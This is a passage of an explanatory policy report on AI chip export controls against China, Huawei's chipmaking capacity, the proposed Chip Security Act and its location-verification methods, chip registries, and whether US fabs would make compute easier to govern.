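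The rule also requires licenses for accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though shipments there for American-owned companies are generally exempt. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS rarely says that other parts of the government wrote its rules.

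The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That would be 10 to 14 percent of the annual total at the October quarter's rate. Nvidia says it has enough demand elsewhere to replace the sales.

Technopolis News also reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, thinks the training may have taken place in data centers outside China. If so, the rule could slow Chinese developers more than the H200 decision helped them.

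Some chips also enter China illegally, though nobody has a reliable count because prosecutors describe only the shipments they find. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

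### What China can make

SMIC makes Huawei's best chips without EUV machines, by using immersion machines to expose each layer several times. TechInsights found a 7-nanometer SMIC processor in a Huawei phone in 2023. In December 2025 it found a newer SMIC process, N+3, that was still less dense than the 5-nanometer process TSMC introduced in 2020, which put SMIC more than five years behind TSMC.

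The table compares accelerators by the two measures in the January rules. The figures for the Ascend 950DT are those Huawei announced in 2025.

| Accelerator | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,000 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 |
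| Nvidia Rubin | Over 100,000 | Over 16,000 |

The 950DT scores lower than the older 910C, possibly because many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, while Huawei had to design the 950 series for SMIC. However, the 950DT has faster memory, which Huawei says it makes itself.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and can do more arithmetic than a 72-GPU rack of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, but SemiAnalysis estimated that it uses almost four times as much electricity. China has plenty of power, so it can supply the extra electricity more easily than most countries could, but making five times as many chips is much harder.

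Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei hoped to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. If Huawei joined the dies in pairs and each pair matched a 910C, the year's output would equal about six weeks of Nvidia's current Rubin shipments. A shortage of memory may have kept actual output lower. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, could produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 accelerators with eight stacks each.

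China's largest data centers show the effect of the export controls. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI estimated on November 6, 2026, that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center. Epoch AI attributes the gap to Huawei making fewer and less efficient chips, rather than to a lack of energy. The comparison covers only one site in each country, and the national gap could be smaller if Chinese companies spread their chips across more sites.

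But Huawei's chips are good enough for some important work. In December 2026, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a finished model is easier than training one because the chips communicate less and programmers can tune the software for a single model. DeepSeek also published its code, which makes it much easier for other developers to move to Ascend. CUDA's advantage in China will shrink as more of them switch.

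### Do the controls preserve a lead or speed up self-reliance?

Supporters of the controls can point to both the quantity and the quality of China's chips. Without the controls, Huawei could order Ascend dies from TSMC on a modern process, and Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's Rubin chips. Chinese developers also appear to still train on Nvidia systems, which suggests that Huawei's chips are not yet an adequate replacement.

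Huang argued for years that the policy would backfire. In April 2026, he said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country," Technopolis News reported. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker hardware and unfamiliar software. The controls gave Huawei customers, whose money and bug reports help it improve. They also gave Chinese toolmakers a protected market at SMIC.

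The H20 and H200 sales were a partial test of this argument. If Chinese demand for Huawei's chips were only a response to the controls, Beijing should have welcomed the chance to buy Nvidia's chips, but it turned most of them away. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks China would rather build demand for its own chips than rely on better American ones. China's "Made in China 2025" plan, which set goals for domestic chipmaking, dates from 2015, long before the chip rules. Still, the test came after five years of restrictions, when Beijing had good reason to expect Washington to cut off supplies again.

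Considering chips and chipmaking machines separately makes the two sides' arguments easier to reconcile. A ban on Nvidia's chips creates demand for Huawei's, while a ban on the machines limits how many Huawei can supply. A government that cared only about slowing China's chip industry might sell China AI chips and withhold all the machines. But those chips would help China train better models right away, which the chip rules are meant to prevent.

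The value of a delay also depends on how soon AI becomes decisive for military and economic power. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, it said, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If the engineers succeed, SMIC could make denser chips without ASML, but building enough machines to match TSMC's output would still take years.

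## The Chip Security Act and other ways to track AI chips

Export controls work only if someone can find out where a chip goes after its first sale. Dies that TSMC made for another designer ended up in Huawei's accelerators, and nobody has a reliable count of the accelerators smuggled into China. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on AI chips after they leave the United States. Researchers have proposed broader systems that would also track chips in American data centers.

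### Why chips are easier to control than software

The usual argument for compute governance comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone with a copy of the data, the algorithms or a finished model can share it at almost no cost, which makes all of them hard to control. Chips are physical objects, and the paper lists four properties that make them easier to govern. The last column of the table shows how much each property depends on TSMC's and Nvidia's dominance.

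| Property | Meaning | What the dependence on TSMC and Nvidia adds |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in data centers that use a lot of power | Little, since a huge data center is visible whoever made its chips |
| Excludable | A seller can refuse to supply a buyer | A lot, because a refused buyer has few other sellers |
| Quantifiable | People can measure, report and verify computing power | Some, because a few companies' records cover most chips |
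| Concentrated supply chain | A few companies dominate design, EUV lithography and manufacturing | Most of it, together with ASML |

If a hundred companies made accelerators, the chips would still be physical and countable, but a regulator would need records from all hundred.

Sastry and colleagues also describe the limits of the approach. Some dangerous models for specialized tasks need little computing power, and better algorithms reduce how much other models need. If that amount halved every year, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years. A rule that covered only the largest data centers would then miss that work.

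### What the Act would require

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Republican Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026). The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

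The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the annual defense bill is looser. Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The mechanism could be any of the following:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
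- regular statements from an American company, or another one that Commerce trusts, that it still controls all the chips
- a location check, in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server
- another method that Commerce considers good enough.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Microsoft might only have to certify that the chips in its own Malaysian data center are still there, while a little-known local company might need location checks. The rule would also cover shipments between foreign countries, which matters because most accelerators come from Taiwan.

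Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and demand the information it needs for this from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or transporting the chip. A foundry that does not design the chips, such as TSMC, would not have to provide the security mechanism that checks their location, but Commerce could still ask it for records.

The amendment does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to the hardware, a kill switch or any other feature that limits what a chip can do. It exempts chips in the United States. Commerce could waive the rules if they overburdened American companies, but would first have to send Congress a detailed analysis.

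The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Commerce would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Nvidia ships about 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month, so exporters and their customers would have to do most of the checking. The estimate does not include what exporters would spend to meet the new license conditions.

Some critics think the Act asks for too little. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them by, for example, borrowing chips for a day. Rehman, who admits having no legal experience, also thinks the deadlines are too long. Commerce has a year to act, and at its current rate Nvidia would ship about 860,000 Rubin GPUs in that time.

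### The vote in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval supporters needed to add it to the defense bill, and he agreed on December 3, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

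The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defense bill on December 8. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for companies to track their chips and that the House could vote on it within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the tracking requirements will probably become law. Their final terms may differ from Huizenga's amendment, since negotiators softened the MATCH Act, which is in the same bill.

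### Nvidia, the supporters and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia later decided to require tracking software for some customers, which makes his account easier to believe.

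Jensen Huang, who resigned in November and has since returned to run Nvidia, told senators on December 3 that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reported. Nvidia has publicly objected specifically to features that would let someone spy on a chip or shut it down.

The Act's supporters, who have little else in common, include Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren, the conservative Heritage Foundation (in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*), and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (in *The Chip Security Act*). Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology also signed a letter of support, according to NBC News. Some supporters could profit from the law, including GeoComply, which sells location verification and co-wrote *The Chip Security Act* (2026) with ASF.

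China's government has treated tracking as a security threat. Its internet regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips when it questioned Nvidia about the H20. The Act does not need China's consent, because it mainly concerns chips in other countries. But Chinese objections could make it harder for Nvidia to sell in China again, since buyers would know their chips might send data to an American server.

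### How a location check works

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum. A location check uses this limit in four steps.

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered.
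4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have traveled.

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance in a vacuum | Maximum distance in optical fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

Most internet traffic goes through fiber, where light travels about a third slower than in a vacuum. A careful verifier would still use the vacuum speed, because a smuggler could send the signal by radio for part of the way.

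If a server in Singapore receives a chip's answer 5 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip must be within 750 kilometers. It cannot be in China, because an answer from the Chinese city of Sanya, about 2,000 kilometers away, would take at least 13 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer. Relaying the signal through a computer in Singapore would not help, because the signal would still have to travel to China and back.

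Congestion and indirect cable routes add delay, so a chip can also seem too far away when it is where its owner says it is. The server can repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply. The test needs much better timing near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to confirm that a chip was still in Vietnam.

The method fails if a smuggler can copy the secret key out of a chip, because a cheap computer in Singapore could then respond in place of an accelerator in Shanghai. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, or it may be broken, in a warehouse or on a network with no internet connection, so someone has to investigate. A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. Accelerators in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would pass the check, which is why Commerce wrote a separate rule on remote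 access.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has a system, Fleet Intelligence, that can estimate where its chips are. The company announced it in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centers, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (young companies that buy GPUs and rent them out) outside the United States to use the free tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

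Fleet Intelligence uses signal delays and server data to judge whether chips are where they should be, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia currently ships about that many Rubin GPUs in six weeks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centers in the same city. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin.

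Nvidia decides which customers the policy applies to and earns money from the companies it would have to report, two weaknesses that a law could fix. Nvidia is appointing a compliance chief who will report to the board as well as to Huang (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). But the program doesn't cover Google's TPUs or AMD's accelerators, and only a government can require the same checks on those.

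### Counting chips at the factory

A location check can find only the chips that a verifier knows about. To learn how many exist, the verifier could start with TSMC's wafers. The number of whole dies on a round wafer is roughly

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

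For a 300-millimeter wafer and an 800-square-millimeter die, the first term is about 88 and the second about 24, which leaves 64 whole dies. If 70 percent of them work and each accelerator uses two, one wafer is enough for 22.4 accelerators and 10,000 wafers for about 224,000.

The yield is the weakest part of the calculation. If TSMC reported a yield of 60 percent when the real figure was 70, the verifier would expect 192,000 accelerators, and another 32,000 could disappear unnoticed. Yields also change from month to month as engineers fix defects. The verifier would therefore need test results for each batch and proof that TSMC had destroyed the faulty dies.

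Other suppliers' records would make cheating harder. A company that hid some of the dies would also have to hide the memory that goes with them, and 224,000 accelerators with eight memory stacks each need about 1.8 million stacks.

| Record | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Wafers started, yields and dies shipped for each design | TSMC |
| Memory stacks sold to each customer | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
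| Dies and memory received, finished packages and failures | TSMC and other packaging companies |
| Serial number and first buyer of each accelerator | Nvidia and other designers |
| Accelerators in each server, and its destination | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron |
| Current location and users | Data center owners |

The first three records show how many accelerators exist, and the last three show where they went. Huawei allegedly got its TSMC dies through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and even a perfect count would not have prevented that. A verifier would also have to use company registers, bank records and visits to the customer to find out who was behind each order.

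Factory records would be far more precise than outside estimates such as Epoch AI's, but they would reveal Nvidia's production plans and TSMC's yields, which the companies keep secret. An auditor could publish the totals and keep the details confidential.

### A registry, cloud reporting and a treaty

Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry and reporting by cloud providers, but they don't all agree on which policies would be desirable. Other researchers have studied how countries could verify an agreement to limit AI development. These proposals need different companies and governments to cooperate.

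| Proposal | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| International chip registry | TSMC, the chip designers, server makers and owners | The US, Taiwan and the countries where the chips are |
| Reporting by cloud providers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and the neoclouds | The US and each country with a large data center |
| Verification of an AI agreement | All of these, plus Huawei and SMIC | The US and China first, then Taiwan and other chipmaking countries |

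A registry would give each accelerator an entry when it leaves the factory, and its owners would report each sale until the chip was destroyed. The record in Huizenga's amendment would be a partial registry, covering exports but not chips that stay in the United States, though American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and keep much of it at home. The United States could start a national registry without other countries' consent, since most of the companies that design these chips are American. But it would need TSMC's records to check what those companies reported, and TSMC would probably want permission from its customers and Taiwan's government before sharing them.

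A registry would also need to include chips sold before it began, but owners have little reason to declare chips they got illegally. Governments could offer an amnesty or let Nvidia deny software updates to unregistered chips. Denying updates would give Nvidia a power that critics of kill switches fear.

Cloud reporting would reveal what people do with the chips. A provider can estimate the size of a training run without seeing the model:

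operations = chips × operations per second × share of peak speed × seconds

In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and might reach 40 percent of that in training, so 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to do that many operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

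A customer could avoid a reporting threshold by splitting the work among several providers, so a regulator would have to combine their reports. The rule would also have to cover companies such as Meta, which train models in their own data centers. Nvidia collects some of this information privately. It now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and what each one needs before it allocates GPUs, according to Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, in The Information. But Nvidia does this partly to decide who gets scarce chips, and it has no duty to share the lists.

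An agreement between the United States and China would be the hardest to verify, because each government would expect the other to cheat. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later show inspectors how it trained the model, and the inspectors would repeat parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. Inspectors would also need to know how many chips each country had, or a developer could run forbidden training on undeclared chips.

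TSMC's records would help track most of the world's accelerators but not Huawei's newer ones, so China would have to open SMIC's fabs to inspectors. The United States would presumably have to accept inspections of its own data centers. China would object to any treaty that Taiwan signed as a state, so TSMC could instead supply its records under a contract, or Taiwan's government could cooperate through the kind of unofficial office it uses to deal with Washington.

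### Security, privacy and lost sales

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that built-in location verification would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Any software that communicates with an outside server can have flaws, and a flaw in Nvidia's software could affect a large share of the world's data centers at once.

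The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location checks use security features that advanced chips already have, and that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The first point is reasonable, since a chip that only signs a random number reveals little and accepts no commands. The second overstates Huizenga's amendment, which says that the Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch but does not stop Nvidia from adding one. The amendment would do little to reassure a buyer who distrusts Nvidia or the US government.

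Location checks threaten privacy less than the broader proposals do. To enforce export controls, Commerce needs to know which country a chip is in, and that reveals little about its users. A registry could show how fast each company was expanding, and cloud reports could expose a developer's plans to competitors or a hostile government. Sastry and colleagues suggest excluding small-scale computing and using methods that hide private data from the regulator. Excluding small-scale computing would protect ordinary users, but a developer like Anthropic would still have to trust the regulator with commercial secrets.

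Chip lobbyists also say that tracking would hurt sales. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, made a similar argument when he urged Congress to leave the chip bills out of the defense bill (Tiahrt 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). A foreign government may not want its most important computers to report to an American company, and it could buy from Huawei instead.

Supporters answer that tracking could increase exports. Without it, Commerce must either refuse sales to countries where smuggling is common or accept that some chips will reach China. Tracking would let it approve more sales and investigate when chips go missing. Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce would have to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms but would not have to adopt them, so exporters could pay for tracking without gaining new customers.

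The loss of sales should be small for the next year or two. While accelerators are scarce, Nvidia could sell a chip that one buyer rejects to another, and Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace Nvidia's in many countries. The objection will be stronger once supply catches up and buyers have more choice.

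## Would factories in the US make AI easier to govern?

A chip registry would need factory records, and most of those records are in Taiwan, where an American search warrant has no force. People who want to govern AI through chips therefore have their own reason to support fabs in Arizona. CSET's *Sustaining and Growing the U.S. Semiconductor Advantage* makes part of this case by arguing that bringing chipmaking to the US while protecting American technology could strengthen US control over the fabs.

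1. A fab in the United States has to obey US law directly.
2. American officials can inspect it and count its chips.
3. It would keep running in a crisis over Taiwan.
4. Rules that rely on chips would therefore be easier to enforce and would last longer.

### What US law already reaches

The United States already has a lot of power over fabs in Taiwan through its export rules, and it can change those rules quickly. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after the Commerce Department filed it, according to Morrison Foerster.

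The fab's location matters even less for chips in American data centers. Congress could require a license for large training runs, or regular reports from data center owners, no matter where the chips were made.

An American fab would mainly give officials more power to compel answers. Congress could let inspectors visit a fab in Phoenix without notice, and prosecutors could charge managers who lied to the inspectors. In Hsinchu, American officials need Taiwan's help or have to threaten TSMC. Their strongest threat is to cut TSMC off from American machines and parts, but that would also stop Nvidia's supply of chips. The threat would be more believable if American fabs could make enough chips to last through the dispute. Arizona's fabs could increase American power over the fabs that stay in Taiwan, and this may be a better argument for building in Arizona than direct legal control over the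 fabs there.

The government would still have to write the rules, and making chips in the US would not make those rules last. President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring companies to report large training runs, and he never enforced the AI diffusion rule. He could have done the same if TSMC had made every chip in Arizona. Local fabs also create opposition to regulation, because a limit on chip production would threaten jobs in Phoenix.

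### What inspectors could count

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs that AI chip production needs at fewer than 20. Most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's 5-nanometer process in 2025, and probably only two or three plants ran it, according to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, the notes to a draft treaty. New fabs in Arizona make this list longer, and inspectors who could visit only those fabs would miss most of the world's chips. The share of computing power they could account for after T years is roughly

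fPT ÷ (S(1−r)^T + PT)

where f is the share of new production they can count, P is yearly production, S is the stock of chips when counting starts and r is the share of old chips that owners retire each year. The table uses the same illustrative numbers as the earlier estimate of a stoppage in Taiwan: a stock of 100, production of 100 a year and 10 percent retirement. A 20 percent share is about what TSMC's finished Arizona campus might have.

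| Years of counting | Inspectors count all production | Inspectors count 20% of production |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 11% |
| 2 | 71% | 14% |
| 3 | 80% | 16% |

Access to TSMC's records in Taiwan would be far more useful for governing AI than inspections in Arizona, and TSMC could share those records without moving any production.

Packaging plants may be the best place to count AI chips, because inspectors there could see how many dies and memory stacks go into each accelerator. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, finds no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield. TSMC still sends its Arizona dies to Taiwan for packaging, so an inspector in Phoenix could count every die made there but couldn't track them into finished accelerators.

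Some chips go missing only after they are sold, and making them in Arizona would not prevent that. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List because it suspected them of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Control during a war

If a war or blockade stopped Taiwan's fabs, the United States would control a much larger share of the remaining production. For example, if Taiwan made 80 percent of the world's advanced chips, Arizona 15 percent and other places 5 percent, losing Taiwan would raise Arizona's share to 75 percent, though of a much smaller total. But few of the dies made in Arizona could become accelerators until American packaging plants open.

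The government might not use this control to restrain AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a war between the United States and China would make negotiations infeasible and could push both countries to develop more advanced AI for military advantage. During such a war, the US government would probably send Arizona's chips to its own AI developers. American fabs would therefore do more to protect the supply of chips than to preserve limits on their use.

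### Subsidy races and foreign suppliers

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" that governments should preserve. He thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. If Japan, Europe and India answer American subsidies with their own, more companies will make advanced chips, and a buyer that one company refuses could try another.

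Concentration is highest in packaging. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, gives advanced packaging a Herfindahl index of 8,100, based on TSMC's share of about 90 percent. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174 and chip design software 2,030. If Amkor and Intel each took 15 percentage points of market share from TSMC, the packaging index would fall by half, to 4,050. Even so, a regulator would need records from only three companies, up from one, and all three would have plants in the United States.

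A new producer in a country that refuses inspections would be a bigger problem. Barnett recommends that governments allow chipmaking machines only into places likely to comply with future verification. Arizona meets this condition only if a future US government would accept inspections.

Much of the supply chain would stay concentrated even if wafer production spread. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment, according to a US government figure in American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*. The Netherlands could refuse to send EUV machines to an American fab, and South Korea could withhold memory. This dependence on other countries would make it harder for the United States to act alone, but it would also make it harder for any one government to abuse its control over AI chips.

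### National control and an agreement with China

Many proposals for limiting AI need China's cooperation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the size of training runs. Its members would track AI chips and check how owners used them.

If most of the chips came from Arizona, China would have to trust American records or send its own inspectors. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that AI developers' reports about themselves cannot replace outside oversight. A government's reports about its own factories have the same weakness.

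Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for inspections between rivals. Under those treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites. But he warns that governments may refuse to open military sites. That could be a problem at Intel, which has to make chips for the Defense Department and could make them in the same fabs as accelerators.

American production would have one diplomatic advantage. The United States could sign a treaty that opened its fabs to Chinese inspectors, while China would object to any treaty that Taiwan signed as a state.

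The two countries would also disagree about which chips to trust. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese "trojan horses" could enter American data centers through existing suppliers, and lists chip production and packaging in Taiwan among the risks. Americans might trust a location check more if the chip came from Arizona, but China would probably trust it less, since it already suspected that Nvidia could track or disable its H20 chips.

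Other countries may fear that the United States will use its control over chips for unrelated purposes. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says one belief behind American AI policy is that the United States can lock other countries into dependence and set conditions on their access to computing power. Moving TSMC's production to the United States would add only a little to this fear, since Nvidia already has to follow US export rules.

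### When the regulator profits from sales

The US government owns almost a tenth of Intel and has collected a 25 percent tariff on H200s bound for China. The stake and the tariff both give it a financial reason to want more chip sales.

The government may have received about $600 million from the H200 in one quarter, a rate that would bring in only about 0.05 percent of annual federal revenue. The Intel stake could influence officials more, because they have presented it as a success and would not want a new rule to lower the share price. France has a similar conflict of interest in nuclear power because the state owns the operator EDF, but a separate regulator oversees safety. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, both made the Intel deal and runs export controls.

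However, chip companies can influence regulators without selling the government shares. The government owned no part of Nvidia, but Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts reports that Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's export control bureau. Commerce reportedly delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and acted only after the case leaked.

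### Four ways to arrange production

| Main location of advanced production | Who could count chips | Who could deny them | Who could track them after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, as now | TSMC, and governments that get its records | The US, through export rules; China could cut off everyone with a blockade | The US, with help from Nvidia and other designers |
| United States | The US government, if it requires reports | The US, though allies could withhold machines or memory | The same as now |
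| Several allied countries | Each government, in its own fabs | The allies, if they agree on whom to refuse | The allies, if they share a registry |
| Separate US-led and Chinese supply chains | Each side, in its own fabs | Neither side alone, because buyers could turn to the other | Each side for its own chips, unless both accept inspections |

Moving production from Taiwan to the United States would make AI chips easier to count and remove China's ability to stop most of the supply with a blockade. It would hardly change chip tracking, which depends on designers, buyers and data center owners.

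Spreading production among allies would reduce the damage from an earthquake or a war without giving one government all the control. But the allies would need common rules, and they are only starting to coordinate. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains as part of an initiative called Pax Silica. The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

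AI would be hardest to govern if chips came from two separate supply chains, and China is already building its own. Rhodium Group compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, under two scenarios. In one, President Trump lets Chinese firms rent from large American cloud companies. In the other, the United States blocks unregulated renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

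| US computing power as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

With strict enforcement, China would have between 6 and 17 percent of combined US and Chinese computing power in 2030. Rhodium Group finds that China's share would then depend mainly on how many chips it can make. TSMC's move to Arizona would change that number very little, but controls on chipmaking machines could change it a lot.

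*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that chip-based rules will work only for a limited time, because they depend on chip manufacturing being concentrated, and China is trying to end that concentration. American factories cannot extend that time.

### Better algorithms, old chips and scattered training

Better algorithms could weaken chip-based rules much faster than in the earlier example, where the computing power needed for the same work halved each year. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The table applies three rates to a training run that needs 100,000 chips today, assuming the same chips and training time.

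| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 chips | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 | Fewer than 1 |

The fastest rate probably could not continue for three years. But even at the slowest rate, a rule for data centers with more than 10,000 chips would miss this training run by the third year. The government would have to keep lowering the threshold and eventually inspect universities and small companies. Frontier developers would still want as many chips as they could get, so the rule would continue to cover the most capable new models. But it would not stop others from reaching abilities that once seemed too dangerous to allow.

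Factory inspectors also can't check chips that companies have already sold. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centers, which makes it easier to find. But Barnett argues that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share. The Center for a New American Security's median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 was 140,000, more than the 100,000 that a frontier model may need. However, they were probably spread among many owners.

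Barnett suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers and letting them rent computing power instead. This would make the chips easier to track, but it would also make small developers more dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Developers could also spread training over many sites, each too small for a regulator to notice. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, so the connections between sites can be much slower. Google DeepMind has shown that this can work with about a hundredth of the usual communication, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

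By July 2026, the largest successful decentralized training run had reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Even if such runs never grew, better algorithms could eventually let them produce a model as capable as today's best. That would take a little over six years if the computing power needed fell threefold each year, or three years if it fell tenfold.

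Running a finished model is much harder to control than training one. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, according to Barnett, and four Rubin GPUs have enough memory to hold them. Once a dangerous model leaks, controlling the factories that make new chips will not stop people from using it on the chips they already have.

### Whether the factories will arrive in time

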